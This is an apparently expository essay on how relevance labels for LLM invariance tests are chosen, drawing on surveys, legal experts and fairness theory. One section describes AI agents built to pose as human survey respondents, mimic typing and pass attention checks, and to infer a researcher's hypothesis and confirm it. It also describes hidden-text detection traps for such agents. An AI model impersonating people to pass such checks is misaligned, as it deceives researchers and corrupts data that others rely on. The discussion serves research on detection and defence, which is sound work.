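# Who decides which features should not matter in AI invariance tests: public surveys, experts, law or moral theory

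## What an invariance test takes for granted

An invariance test checks an AI system's judgment when nobody has the right answer. The tester takes a case, changes one feature that should make no difference, gives both versions to the system and compares the answers. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) opens with a hiring example in which a model reads two CVs that are identical except for the name, James Smith on one and Jamal Washington on the other, and recommends only James for interview. We can call that a fault without deciding whether either man deserves the interview. Researchers now run such tests on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) in fields where the answers carry moral or legal weight, including bail, sentencing, lending and medical care.

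An invariance test depends on an earlier decision that some feature, such as the name on a CV, should not matter. Few people would object to ignoring a name, but many would object to ignoring a defendant's hard childhood, and the test's results depend on that decision. A perturbation is the edit that turns a case into its altered version. A relevance label records the decision on whether a perturbation should be allowed to change the judgment, and the label's source is the people, text or theory the tester took it from.

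### Judgments without an answer key

Benchmarks of moral judgment usually score models against a reference standard, such as the majority view of paid annotators or the verdict of an expert panel. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of LLMs. In 52 of them (75%), researchers used a reference standard, and in 28 (41%) they checked whether judgments stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions; some did both. Snoswell and his co-authors think the field relies too heavily on reference standards. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, and those questions often have no single correct answer to score against.

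In law, it is also hard to establish whether a decision was correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that nobody can verify a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is then jailed, and that courts of appeal exist partly because people dispute whether decisions were correct.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, test whether models list the same morally relevant features of a story after noise is added. They rightly stress that comparing two answers takes no judgment about the quality of either, which is why the method scales to thousands of cases. But someone still has to judge whether the added noise changes which features are morally relevant.

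### The rule of Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr gave the idea a general form. Suppose that some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, which a person can check. Suppose also that whenever P holds of the inputs, a relation Q must hold of the true answers, whatever those answers are. A model M is consistent if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(M(x₁), M(x₂), …).

If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, because true answers would satisfy Q. The tester knows this without knowing which answer is wrong.

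Invariance is the simplest case. P is the condition that two inputs are equivalent, and Q is the condition that the answers match or nearly match. Another case is monotonicity. For example, the men's 100-metre world record can only fall over time, so a model that forecasts a slower record for 2036 than for 2032 has got at least one forecast wrong. Fluri and colleagues preferred rules that always hold, even though this meant finding fewer faults.

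The researchers tested the rule on legal judgments in two experiments, both using models that developers have long since replaced. In one, a classifier built on legal-BERT, a language model for legal text, used the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases to predict whether there had been a violation. It was right 82% of the time on the test set. The researchers sampled 500 cases, picked ten facts at random from each, had GPT-3.5-turbo write three paraphrases of each fact, and checked by hand that the meaning had survived. Paraphrasing a single fact seldom changed the classifier's decision, and did so only where its original estimate had been close to 50%. When they instead paraphrased the fact to which the classifier gave most weight, the decision flipped in 50% of the cases where it had predicted no violation and in 7% of those where it had predicted one.

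In the other experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo had to say whether suspects should get bail. The rule was monotonic, meaning that a worse criminal record must never improve the answer. Fluri and colleagues used the records of 1,560 suspects from ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a tool for scoring the risk of reoffending. For each suspect they made ten variants, five with a slightly worse criminal record and five with a slightly better one, and kept the demographic details the same. With its randomness setting at zero, the model broke the rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. Only 10 of the 78 cases involved a switch between yes and no. The others involved answers in which the model was undecided or deferred to the judge.

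### Where the moral premise comes in

Fluri and colleagues also tested chess engines, where P follows from the rules of the game. If White and Black exchange their positions and everything else stays equivalent, the evaluation must stay the same, and an amateur can confirm this. A paraphrase test depends instead on two passages meaning the same thing, and sometimes the meaning changes slightly. In a sample that Fluri and colleagues print from their human rights experiment, one paraphrase changes plots of land in another village to plots in another town. Ignoring that difference assumes that no court would care about it, which is surely true but is already a claim about law.

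The bail rule also needs a moral premise, as a footnote in the paper shows. Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because they considered it definitely unfair to grant bail to someone with more or worse crimes, whereas the true chance of reoffending might conceivably fall after some number of crimes. The step from P to Q therefore depends on a premise about fairness that nearly everyone accepts but that logic alone does not supply.

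Other tests require bolder assumptions about what shouldn't matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether short emotional stories placed before moral scenarios sway a model. The researchers kept mild material, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, and removed stories about events like a death in the family, since bereavement could plausibly excuse a person from ordinary duties. The choice seems sensible, but it depends on the researchers' own view of what counts as an excuse.

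Basu and Chakraborty divide the features of a case into relevant ones (qualifications, evidence, case facts) and irrelevant ones (name, race, phrasing, and the source of a credential). Classing the source as irrelevant is questionable. One of their edits replaces a study from Harvard Medical School with one from a community college, and a reader who cannot inspect either study has some reason to trust one more than the other. In their finance cases, where an edit might replace a leading bank's top analyst with a retail investor's blog, such changes altered 22.6% of recommendations, the highest rate they found for any field. Whether this shows bias or ordinary caution depends on whether the source is classed as irrelevant. The same is true of their main finding, that models react more to authority (5.8% of pairs on average) than to demographic features (2.2%).

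Reading the text more closely will not settle such disputes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a harmless edit as one that leaves the correct verdict unchanged, so calling an edit harmless is a claim about the correct verdict. The size of the edit is not a reliable guide, because changing two words can alter that verdict and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the question put to the model. Making a passage more formal does not affect whether its claims go beyond the evidence, but it does matter if the question is about tone.

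### One burglary, four edits

A hypothetical sentencing case shows how the premises differ. A 26-year-old white man has pleaded guilty to breaking into a closed electronics shop at night and taking goods worth $2,000. Nobody was in the building, and he was unarmed. The model must choose between prison and a community sentence.

| Edit | Change to the text | Premise behind the test |
|---|---|---|
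| Paraphrase | "Breaking into a closed shop" becomes "forcing entry to a shop after closing time" | The two phrases mean the same |
| Ethnicity | The defendant is Black | Ethnicity must not affect a sentence |
| Sympathetic biography | He grew up in foster care and now supports a younger sister | Hardship and family duties do not bear on the sentence |
| Prior conviction | He has a burglary conviction from three years ago | An earlier offence may make the sentence harsher, never lighter |

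Judging the paraphrase requires competence in English. The premise about ethnicity is moral and legal, but hardly anyone who writes such tests would dispute it. People disagree more about the biography. Some think that a hard start in life lessens blame, while others think that two men who did the same thing should get the same sentence. For the prior conviction, most testers would replace invariance with a monotonic rule like the one in the bail experiment, but a tester who thinks that a man has already been punished enough for his earlier crime would keep invariance.

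### False alarms, misses and the flip rate

A wrong label can cause a false alarm or a miss. Suppose the burglar's biography does bear on a just sentence, but the tester has labelled it irrelevant. If a model rightly responds to the biography, the test counts that response as an error, which is a false alarm. A miss occurs when a model responds to an irrelevant feature and the test doesn't record it, either because the tester labelled the feature relevant or because nobody thought to test it. For example, if a model is harsher on burglars from one part of town but no edit ever changes the address, the results won't show the problem.

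A little algebra shows how much false alarms can distort a score. Take all the pairs with the label "irrelevant", and let e be the share whose label is wrong. On the correctly labelled pairs, a share 1 − e of the total, the model changes its answer at some rate f, which ought to be low. On the mislabelled pairs it changes its answer at rate r, which ought to be high, since there the edit matters. The tester cannot tell the groups apart and sees only the mixture:

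observed flip rate = (1 − e)f + er.

As an illustration, suppose that 20% of the edits labelled irrelevant are in fact relevant (e = 0.2), and that the model's answer flips on 2% of the truly irrelevant edits (f = 0.02) and 80% of the relevant ones (r = 0.8). In 1,000 pairs, the 800 with correct labels produce 16 flips and the 200 with wrong labels produce 160. The observed error rate is therefore 17.6%, although the model errs on only 2% of the truly irrelevant edits, and 160 of the 176 flips are false alarms. With the same f and r, false alarms would equal genuine faults if only about 2.4% of the labels were wrong.

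Comparing models makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues asked seven LLM judges (models that grade other texts) whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict. At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. With f = 0.055, r = 0.319 and again e = 0.2, the formula gives an observed rate of 10.8%. The task is different, so this figure only illustrates the arithmetic. Still, a model with those rates would get a better score than the imaginary one despite being worse on both counts. In the extreme, a model that gives every defendant the same sentence never flips at all. Kilov and colleagues concede that their own method would count a model that answered with generic boilerplate as perfectly invariant,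 so they call invariance necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

Real flip rates are often so small that a modest labelling error is enough to produce a finding. Basu and Chakraborty report overall rates between 1.1% and 7.7% for eleven models. They put the background noise at about 5%, based on 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models change a verdict 2–9% of the time when an item is merely repeated or a random string is inserted. If models respond to relevant edits 80% of the time, wrong labels on about 7% of the authority pairs would be enough to generate the whole 5.8%. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of judicial fairness in LLMs, separates random inconsistency from bias by looking for a systematic shift in one direction. This helps with noise but not with bad labels, because a model that rightly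 responds to a relevant feature will also shift in one direction.

### What agreement between labellers can show

Nobody can observe e directly, since that would take the missing answer key. What a tester can measure is whether people who label the same edits independently agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who mark nearly everything "irrelevant" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

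κ = (pₒ − p_c) / (1 − p_c),

where pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_c the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Say two annotators label 100 edits. Both call 70 irrelevant and 10 relevant, and they split on the remaining 20, ten in each direction. They agree on 80%. Each used "irrelevant" 80 times and "relevant" 20 times, so chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Had each used the labels equally often, the same 80% would have given 0.6. For more than two annotators researchers use a relative, Fleiss' kappa; *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) set 0.60 as the minimum for its expert ratings.

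High agreement doesn't rule out a high e, because two annotators with the same blind spot can reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong. A small sample can also hide errors. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check whether the details added to their stories were irrelevant, and stopped after 30 stories, with almost total agreement. Even if the experts were never wrong and found no errors in those 30, an error rate of nearly 10% in the full set would still be consistent with the result at the usual 95% level. In a flip-rate test with the illustrative f and r above, an error rate of 10% would raise the observed rate from 2% to 9.8%.

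### Who says what counts as similar

Computer scientists met the same question more than a decade ago, in work on fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assumed a metric d(x, y), which gives the distance between two people for the task in question, and required that

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

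where Mx is the classifier's probability distribution over outcomes for person x, and D the distance between two such distributions. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. At distance zero the two must get identical treatment, which is invariance. And as with invariance, a classifier that treats everybody the same passes trivially.

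The mathematics works for any metric but doesn't specify where the metric should come from. Dwork and colleagues say that justifying access to a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also quote the economist Caterina Calsamiglia as saying that philosophers of equal opportunity differ mainly over which characteristics are irrelevant. A later paper, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), suggests asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, which reduces the work but doesn't settle who should be on the panel.

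For moral and legal tests of AI, the tester can decide which features should not matter in several ways. The tester can survey the public, ask lawyers which facts of a case should count, or ask moral philosophers, who have thought longest about relevance. Statutes and sentencing guidelines contain lists that somebody with authority has already approved, and the tester could also derive a list from a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism. Another option is a mini-public, a group of citizens usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, who might judge better after hearing evidence and arguing with each other. Language models are the cheapest source of labels, but they are also the kind of system being tested.

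## Asking the public which features matter

The simplest way to get a relevance label is to ask ordinary people. Because the decisions affect them, defendants, job applicants and neighbours of people out on bail have a stake in which facts a system uses, whether or not they know any law. A tester can also survey enough people to measure disagreement. A split among 200 respondents shows roughly how contested an edit is, which a tie between two experts cannot. People who read both versions of a case can also notice when an automatic edit has changed more than the tester intended.

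These opinions also affect how people respond to algorithms. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies of what people consider fair in algorithms. In one study, on university admissions, students who saw the algorithm's procedure as fair were less inclined to protest against it or leave the university.

### Ten facts about a defendant

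*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a widely cited survey about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Fluri and colleagues later used COMPAS data for their bail experiment. The researchers who ran the survey told 576 people in the United States that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide who gets bail. They named a kind of information the program used, gave a sample question such as "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?", and asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using it was fair. The survey covered ten kinds of information, all from the COMPAS questionnaire.

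Of the respondents, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. The other 380 came from a survey firm that matched its sample to the census. These are the ratings from the MTurk group, rounded to whole percentages:

| Information about the defendant | Mean rating | Unfair (1–3) | Neutral (4) | Fair (5–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% | 3% | 95% |
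| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% | 7% | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Criminal attitudes | 3.63 | 51% | 9% | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 64% | 7% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
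| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 71% | 8% | 21% |

To measure consensus, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which is highest when answers spread evenly over the options. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the shares answering unfair, neutral and fair,

consensus = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3,

which gives 1 if everybody agrees and 0 if the three camps are equal. Current charges scored 0.78 and the defendant's own record 0.75. Nothing else scored above 0.29. On criminal attitudes (whether the defendant thinks, for instance, that a hungry person has a right to steal), 51% said "unfair", but with 196 respondents the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the survey doesn't even show which side the majority is on.

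Most respondents objected to five of the ten inputs, and none of the five is race or gender. A tester who thinks of bias as a matter of names and ethnicity would never edit a defendant's school grades or his friends' arrests. These ratings give testers a reason to edit such features, which they would otherwise miss.

### Do people disagree about facts or about fairness?

Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors also wanted to know why people disagreed. They proposed eight "latent properties" of a feature that might influence people's answers. Four are whether the feature can be assessed reliably, whether it is relevant to the decision, whether it is private, and whether the person can change it by choice (volitionality). The other four are causal: whether the feature makes a breach of bail more likely, whether using it feeds a vicious cycle, whether using it harms legally protected groups, and whether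 membership of such a group produces the feature. In a pilot, respondents cited relevance in 74% of their explanations, and fewer than 3% gave a reason outside the list.

In the main survey, respondents rated each feature on all eight properties and on fairness. The researchers then trained a single logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from a person's property ratings whether they would call the feature fair. It was right 88% of the time for the MTurk group and 87% for the census-matched group. A single model should not predict this accurately if people weigh the properties very differently. The researchers concluded that people disagree mostly about the facts behind a feature, such as whether living in a rough area leads someone to breach bail, and much less about how to weigh those facts. Agreement was lowest on the causal questions.

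Relevance had by far the largest effect. Each extra point on the seven-point relevance scale multiplied the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47, which would raise a 50% chance of that answer to about 71%. The next largest odds ratios were 1.29 for causing the outcome and 1.27 for reliability. The two properties closest to discrimination had no significant effect.

Because of how the survey item is worded, I doubt that the relevance score shows a disagreement about facts. If it did, a tester could hope to settle much of the disagreement with data.

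Respondents rated whether information about the feature was "relevant for making this decision". Someone who thinks a man's friends should not count against him will probably rate them as less relevant for that reason. The question then partly measures the moral judgment it is supposed to explain, and some disagreement that looks factual may be moral.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and bail. Some read about an algorithm that ignored demographic groups, others about one that favoured historically marginalised groups or one that favoured privileged groups. Whatever their politics, race or gender, participants approved of the group-blind algorithm and condemned the one that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about the one that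 favoured marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the group-blind algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. For bail, racial minorities and the majority were divided in the same way.

Lima and colleagues traced the split to beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised, which again looks like a dispute about facts. Yet telling some participants that hiring or bail was systematically unjust did not change their opinions of the favouring algorithm. The text they read named no groups, so they may have kept their own ideas of who the victims were. A more specific account might change opinions.

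The split also complicates the ethnicity edit in the burglary case. Every camp would accept a model that ignores ethnicity, but some people would also accept a model that is more lenient when the defendant is Black, and that model would fail an invariance test.

### Pairs that a word swap gets wrong

A general rating of "neighbourhood safety" doesn't settle how to treat a particular edit. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) asked people about specific edits. They studied software that flags toxic online comments. Testers of such software commonly use word lists to replace terms for one demographic group with terms for another, assuming that the verdict should stay the same.

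The assumption fails for what researchers call asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs of similar sentences that should not be treated the same way. In Dorner's example, the swap turns a complaint that a film is "so old" into "so gay", which uses a word for gay people as an insult. A moderator could rightly keep the first comment and delete the second, so a test that required the same verdict for both would raise a false alarm. Swaps can also produce nonsense, as when "white house" becomes "black house".

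Dorner and colleagues showed MTurk workers pairs of comments and asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one but not the other. Workers could answer that both comments deserved the same treatment, that either could fairly be deleted alone, or that only a particular one could. The third answer lets the public supply a one-way rule, like the rule that a worse criminal record must never help a suspect get bail.

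In the first study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs, which swapped men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people. The majority called for equal treatment in 94–98% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers had generated them. Only 83–86% of individual answers did so, which means the majority votes understate how much the workers disagreed.

The second study used 500 pairs drawn at random from a wider pool, and five workers judged each pair. A majority of the five wanted equal treatment for 78.8% of the pairs, and 70.9% of individual answers favored it. Support may have been lower than in the first study because this pool also included swaps between categories, which could be stranger. In one pair from the project, "boys" became "Hindus" in a comment about people who don't go fishing on their holidays, and the new version can read as mockery of a religion.

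According to the workers' judgments, a tester who labelled every pair in that pool "irrelevant" would be wrong on 21.2% of them. That is close to the 20% in the earlier illustration, where about nine in ten of the recorded errors were false alarms.

One rater per pair is not enough to prevent this. To save money, Dorner and colleagues collected a single answer for each of 5,490 pairs and trained a classifier to predict them. They then chose 500 pairs that both the worker and the classifier had marked for equal treatment, picking those where the classifier's predictions were least certain, and asked two more workers about each. For 47% of these pairs, both new workers disagreed with the first, which overturned the label. The error rate across the whole set was presumably lower, because these were the most doubtful pairs. Even after the researchers retrained the classifier on the corrected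 labels, at its standard setting it identified only 28.6% of the pairs that people thought deserved different treatment.

### Whose opinions a survey collects

Online workers are not a cross-section of the public. In the COMPAS survey, 57% of the MTurk group were liberal, against 33% of the population, and 51% had a degree, against 30%. *Generative Gap Filling*, a 2026 legal study, found that its 465 lay respondents from Prolific, a newer recruitment platform, were more educated and more liberal than the country. It treats this as the most important difference between its sample and the population. Political views affect the answers. In studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, conservatives considered race and gender fairer to use than liberals did. People also tended to judge an algorithm fairer when its decision favored them.

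A representative panel is the obvious remedy for a skewed sample. In the COMPAS survey, 380 census-matched respondents ranked the ten features by fairness in much the same order as the MTurk group, so the MTurk group's tilt did not distort the ranking much. But the census-matched respondents agreed less with each other, and for the same property ratings, their odds of calling a feature fair were 1.54 times those of the MTurk group. Labels near the middle of the table could therefore flip with the choice of panel. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspect that a more diverse sample has more diverse opinions. Careless answers from the census-matched panel could also explain the pattern, since the researchers considered the MTurk answers to be of higher quality.

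A sample that matches the national population also includes few people from small groups that a decision may affect heavily. Black people made up 12% of the census-matched sample, or about 46 respondents, so the margin of error for their answers is about 14 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise given what Lima and colleagues found about race and bail, and a tester would do better to recruit extra respondents from such groups and report their answers separately.

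There is much less evidence from outside the West. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected the reasoning they found to depend on a society's norms, and called for similar surveys elsewhere. Until those surveys are done, researchers can only guess whether people in Lagos or Jakarta would agree with labels from American raters.

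### How the question shapes the answer

Respondents who oppose the use of race may change their minds when the question mentions its effects. In a study by Nyarko and colleagues, summarised by Starke and colleagues, people generally disliked including race and gender in a tool for pretrial decisions, but support rose substantially once the researchers explained that including them could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Neither wording is neutral, because the first leaves respondents to guess at the consequences and the second draws their attention to a single consequence chosen by the researcher.

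Other changes in wording have less effect. Dorner and colleagues asked the workers who judged the 720 pairs for their own view and for what the average American would say, and the two sets of answers differed by at most about one percentage point.

Some respondents misunderstand the task. Dorner's pilots attracted so many bots, malicious workers and confused ones that the researchers added an entrance test, in which workers had to answer nine of ten fairly obvious pairs correctly. Each later batch of eleven questions contained another obvious pair as an attention check, and workers had to explain one of their answers in writing. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had five people think aloud while answering draft questions, and Lima and colleagues explained what bail is before asking about it. Such steps surely reduce noise, but an entrance test admits only people who share the researchers' view of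 the easy cases, which may make the public look more united than it is.

### Survey answers written by AI

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to show that a coherent answer is no longer decent evidence of a human respondent. The program reads each survey page and passes the question to a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini), along with an invented biography and all the answers so far. It then enters the reply with plausible reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that confirmed it, so in a survey about which features matter, it could give testers the labels they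 already expected.

Westwood showed that AI agents can answer online surveys, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often they do in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave twelve detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents, then kept the five tests that people almost always passed and agents often failed. The most effective test checked for suspicious pasting and for typing that was unnaturally fast or regular. Others used instructions hidden in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk.

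These rates matter most for contested features. Suppose 51% of human respondents consider a feature unfair to use, as with criminal attitudes, and every flagged answer comes from a machine. Machine answers could then move the result to anywhere from 48% to 54% at Prolific's rate, or from 30% to 71% at MTurk's. Zhang and colleagues saw such a shift when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 0.86 among the people tested in person and 2.33 on MTurk, where it fell to 1.22 after they removed the flagged answers.

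Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates his case and conflates distinct risks; one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded preprint whose authors flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector. But Zhang's university team, using its own tests, also found Prolific close to the in-person rate and MTurk far worse. Both of the big labelling studies above relied on MTurk before chatbots were in common use, but anyone repeating them now should probably use a different platform.

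Some people also take surveys themselves but have a chatbot write their answers, which Zhang's tests may not catch. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents admitted using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though this alone doesn't prove they used a chatbot. Chatbot use makes written explanations, which Dorner uses as a check, less reliable. Respondents have less reason to use a chatbot for relevance labels, which take only a click.

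Survey designers still have some defences. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends explicit instructions about AI use, keystroke tracking and open-ended attention checks. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that data in the structure of a web survey can help an agent solve the survey's attention checks, so designers also need to check what data the page exposes to agents. Video checks look promising for now. In a study cited by *Generative Gap Filling*, 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17% of AI agents.

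### From an opinion to a label

Even a perfect survey would only establish what people think. The fact that 70% of respondents consider it unfair to use a defendant's social life does not make that feature irrelevant without a further premise. That premise might be that the people who live under a system are entitled to decide which features it uses. A tester who accepts this needs a sample that represents those people, and cannot overrule their answers because an expert has a better argument.

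Or the tester might think that most people are usually right about which features matter. In that case, asking more people helps only if the typical rater does better than chance. If 201 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this effect. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and it will typically be just as large.

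Grgić-Hlača and colleagues avoid both premises. They call their work descriptive and do not claim that the shared reasoning they found is objectively true. A tester can be just as careful by reporting that a model changed its bail recommendation in response to facts that 70% of respondents considered unfair to use, without calling the change an error. Dorner and colleagues caution against using their labels directly in high-stakes applications, partly because their raters were neither the people affected nor experts in discrimination law.

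## Asking lawyers to mark the relevant facts

Raters without legal training are at a serious disadvantage in a legal test, because which facts count in court depends partly on doctrine that most people have never studied. *LEEC* (Xue, Kong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of facts taken from Chinese criminal judgments, provides an example. Chinese law distinguishes a recidivist (*leifan*) from a person with a previous criminal record (*qianke*), which people without legal training easily confuse. Roughly, a recidivist is someone who commits another serious crime within five years of finishing a prison sentence, and courts must punish him more heavily. If the burglar with the three-year-old conviction were on trial in China, a lawyer would ask whether he went to prison for it, but a lay rater probably wouldn't.

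Mistakes about the law can spoil a dataset. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked an older collection of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. In its training set, 3,549 cases were labelled "no violation", but the Court had reached that finding in only 652 of them. The Court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it never decided whether anyone had violated the applicant's rights.

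Lawyers can also give reasons that other people can check. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two human rights lawyers mark the relevant facts in cases from the same court. Under the guidelines, which the lawyers helped write, a fact is typically relevant because it relates to a requirement of a legal rule. Most dates in a case file don't matter, for instance, but the date of an arrest does if the law lets the police hold a suspect for only 24 hours. Anyone who doubts a label can look up the rule. An annotator also only has to know which facts the law excludes, which is easier than ignoring them when passing sentence.

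### How far two experts agreed

Two lawyers marked the relevant facts in cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and they often marked different passages. One had worked at the Court, including as a case lawyer. The other was a visiting law professor who had spent three months there as a trainee. They practised on ten cases and then marked 40 more, which became the dataset RAVE. Applicants often allege violations of several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the lawyers treated each article separately, which gave 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, they read the facts, predicted whether the Court would find a violation, and highlighted the passages that supported their prediction.

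The researchers compared the highlights word by word, leaving out common words such as "the". Cohen's kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. In 25 of the 76 pairs it was 0.2 or lower.

An average case had 2,764 words, of which the former Court lawyer highlighted 485 and the professor 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both highlighted roughly 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 expected by chance. Each lawyer left more than half of the other's highlighted words unmarked.

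### Why they disagreed

Xu and colleagues listed possible causes with the two lawyers. Some causes lie in the text. The law may be open to several readings, since the drafters of the Convention deliberately used abstract terms. The account of the facts may be long or repetitive, because many court officials write these accounts. Or the text may lack context that a lawyer needs, especially the applicant's exact allegations. Other causes relate to the annotator: carelessness or awkward software, personal opinions and training, and changes over time in the annotator's views or in the case law.

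To find out which causes mattered, the researchers chose measurable signs for several of them and compared the kappas of pairs with and without each sign.

| Suspected cause | Sign | Mean kappa with the sign | Mean kappa without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The Court's database omits the allegation | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Missing context | The case concerns Article 6 (fair trial) | 0.15 | 0.26 |
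| Uncertain law | The judges' vote was split | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Uncertain law | The Court lists it as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The Court's database tends to list only the main allegation. The researchers added the missing subsidiary allegations by hand, but the lawyers didn't know which ones were subsidiary, and in those pairs they hardly agreed. Nobody had told them which of Article 6's many sub-parts was at issue, either. Agreement also fell as the number of paragraphs rose (correlation −0.27). Agreement was higher where the judges had split, which the researchers suggest may be because the case law had since settled.

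Xu and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that disagreement came mainly from missing information about the allegations. Kappa averaged only 0.28 even where the database had not omitted the allegation. The averages imply that about 15 of the 76 pairs involved an omitted allegation, so raising agreement in those pairs to the level of the rest would lift the overall mean only from 0.24 to 0.28. Other gaps in the context may have affected the remaining pairs, but the study measured few of those gaps.

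### Agreement on words and agreement on facts

A test designer needs to know whether lawyers agree about facts, and comparing their highlights word by word can understate that agreement. Suppose two lawyers read a text of 1,000 words and consider the same ten facts relevant. One highlights a whole sentence of 15 words for each fact, and the other highlights only the 5 words at its core. Their kappa is 0.46, although they agree completely about the facts. If four of the ten facts also appear twice and the lawyers mark different mentions of them, kappa drops to 0.24, the same as RAVE's average.

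Under RAVE's guidelines, lawyers were supposed to mark a repeated fact only once, usually at its first mention, unless the repetition itself mattered. Such mismatches were therefore probably rarer than in the example, but the published figures don't show how rare. Word counts can also hide disagreement, because two lawyers may highlight the same sentence for different reasons. The researchers report that the two experts' highlights overlapped more when the experts predicted different outcomes, although the paper's description of the coding would imply the opposite. If the reported result is right, lawyers can agree on which facts matter, which is all a relevance label requires, and still disagree about what follows from them.

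Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement. For LEEC, law students used a 155-page guideline to record 159 details of each case, such as whether the defendant had confessed. The project reports a kappa of 0.71. But the students were finding facts in a text and did not have to decide which ones mattered.

Preparatory work by Namazov and colleagues comes closer to a judgment of relevance. Legal experts read 329 passages that software had extracted from five human rights cases, and judged whether each passage supported the finding of a violation. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters, was 0.73 for one extraction method and 0.53 for the other. Most of this agreement was on rejections, since by majority the experts rejected 94% of the passages. Many passages were garbled fragments, so the task was probably easier than judging real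 facts.

### Passages chosen by software

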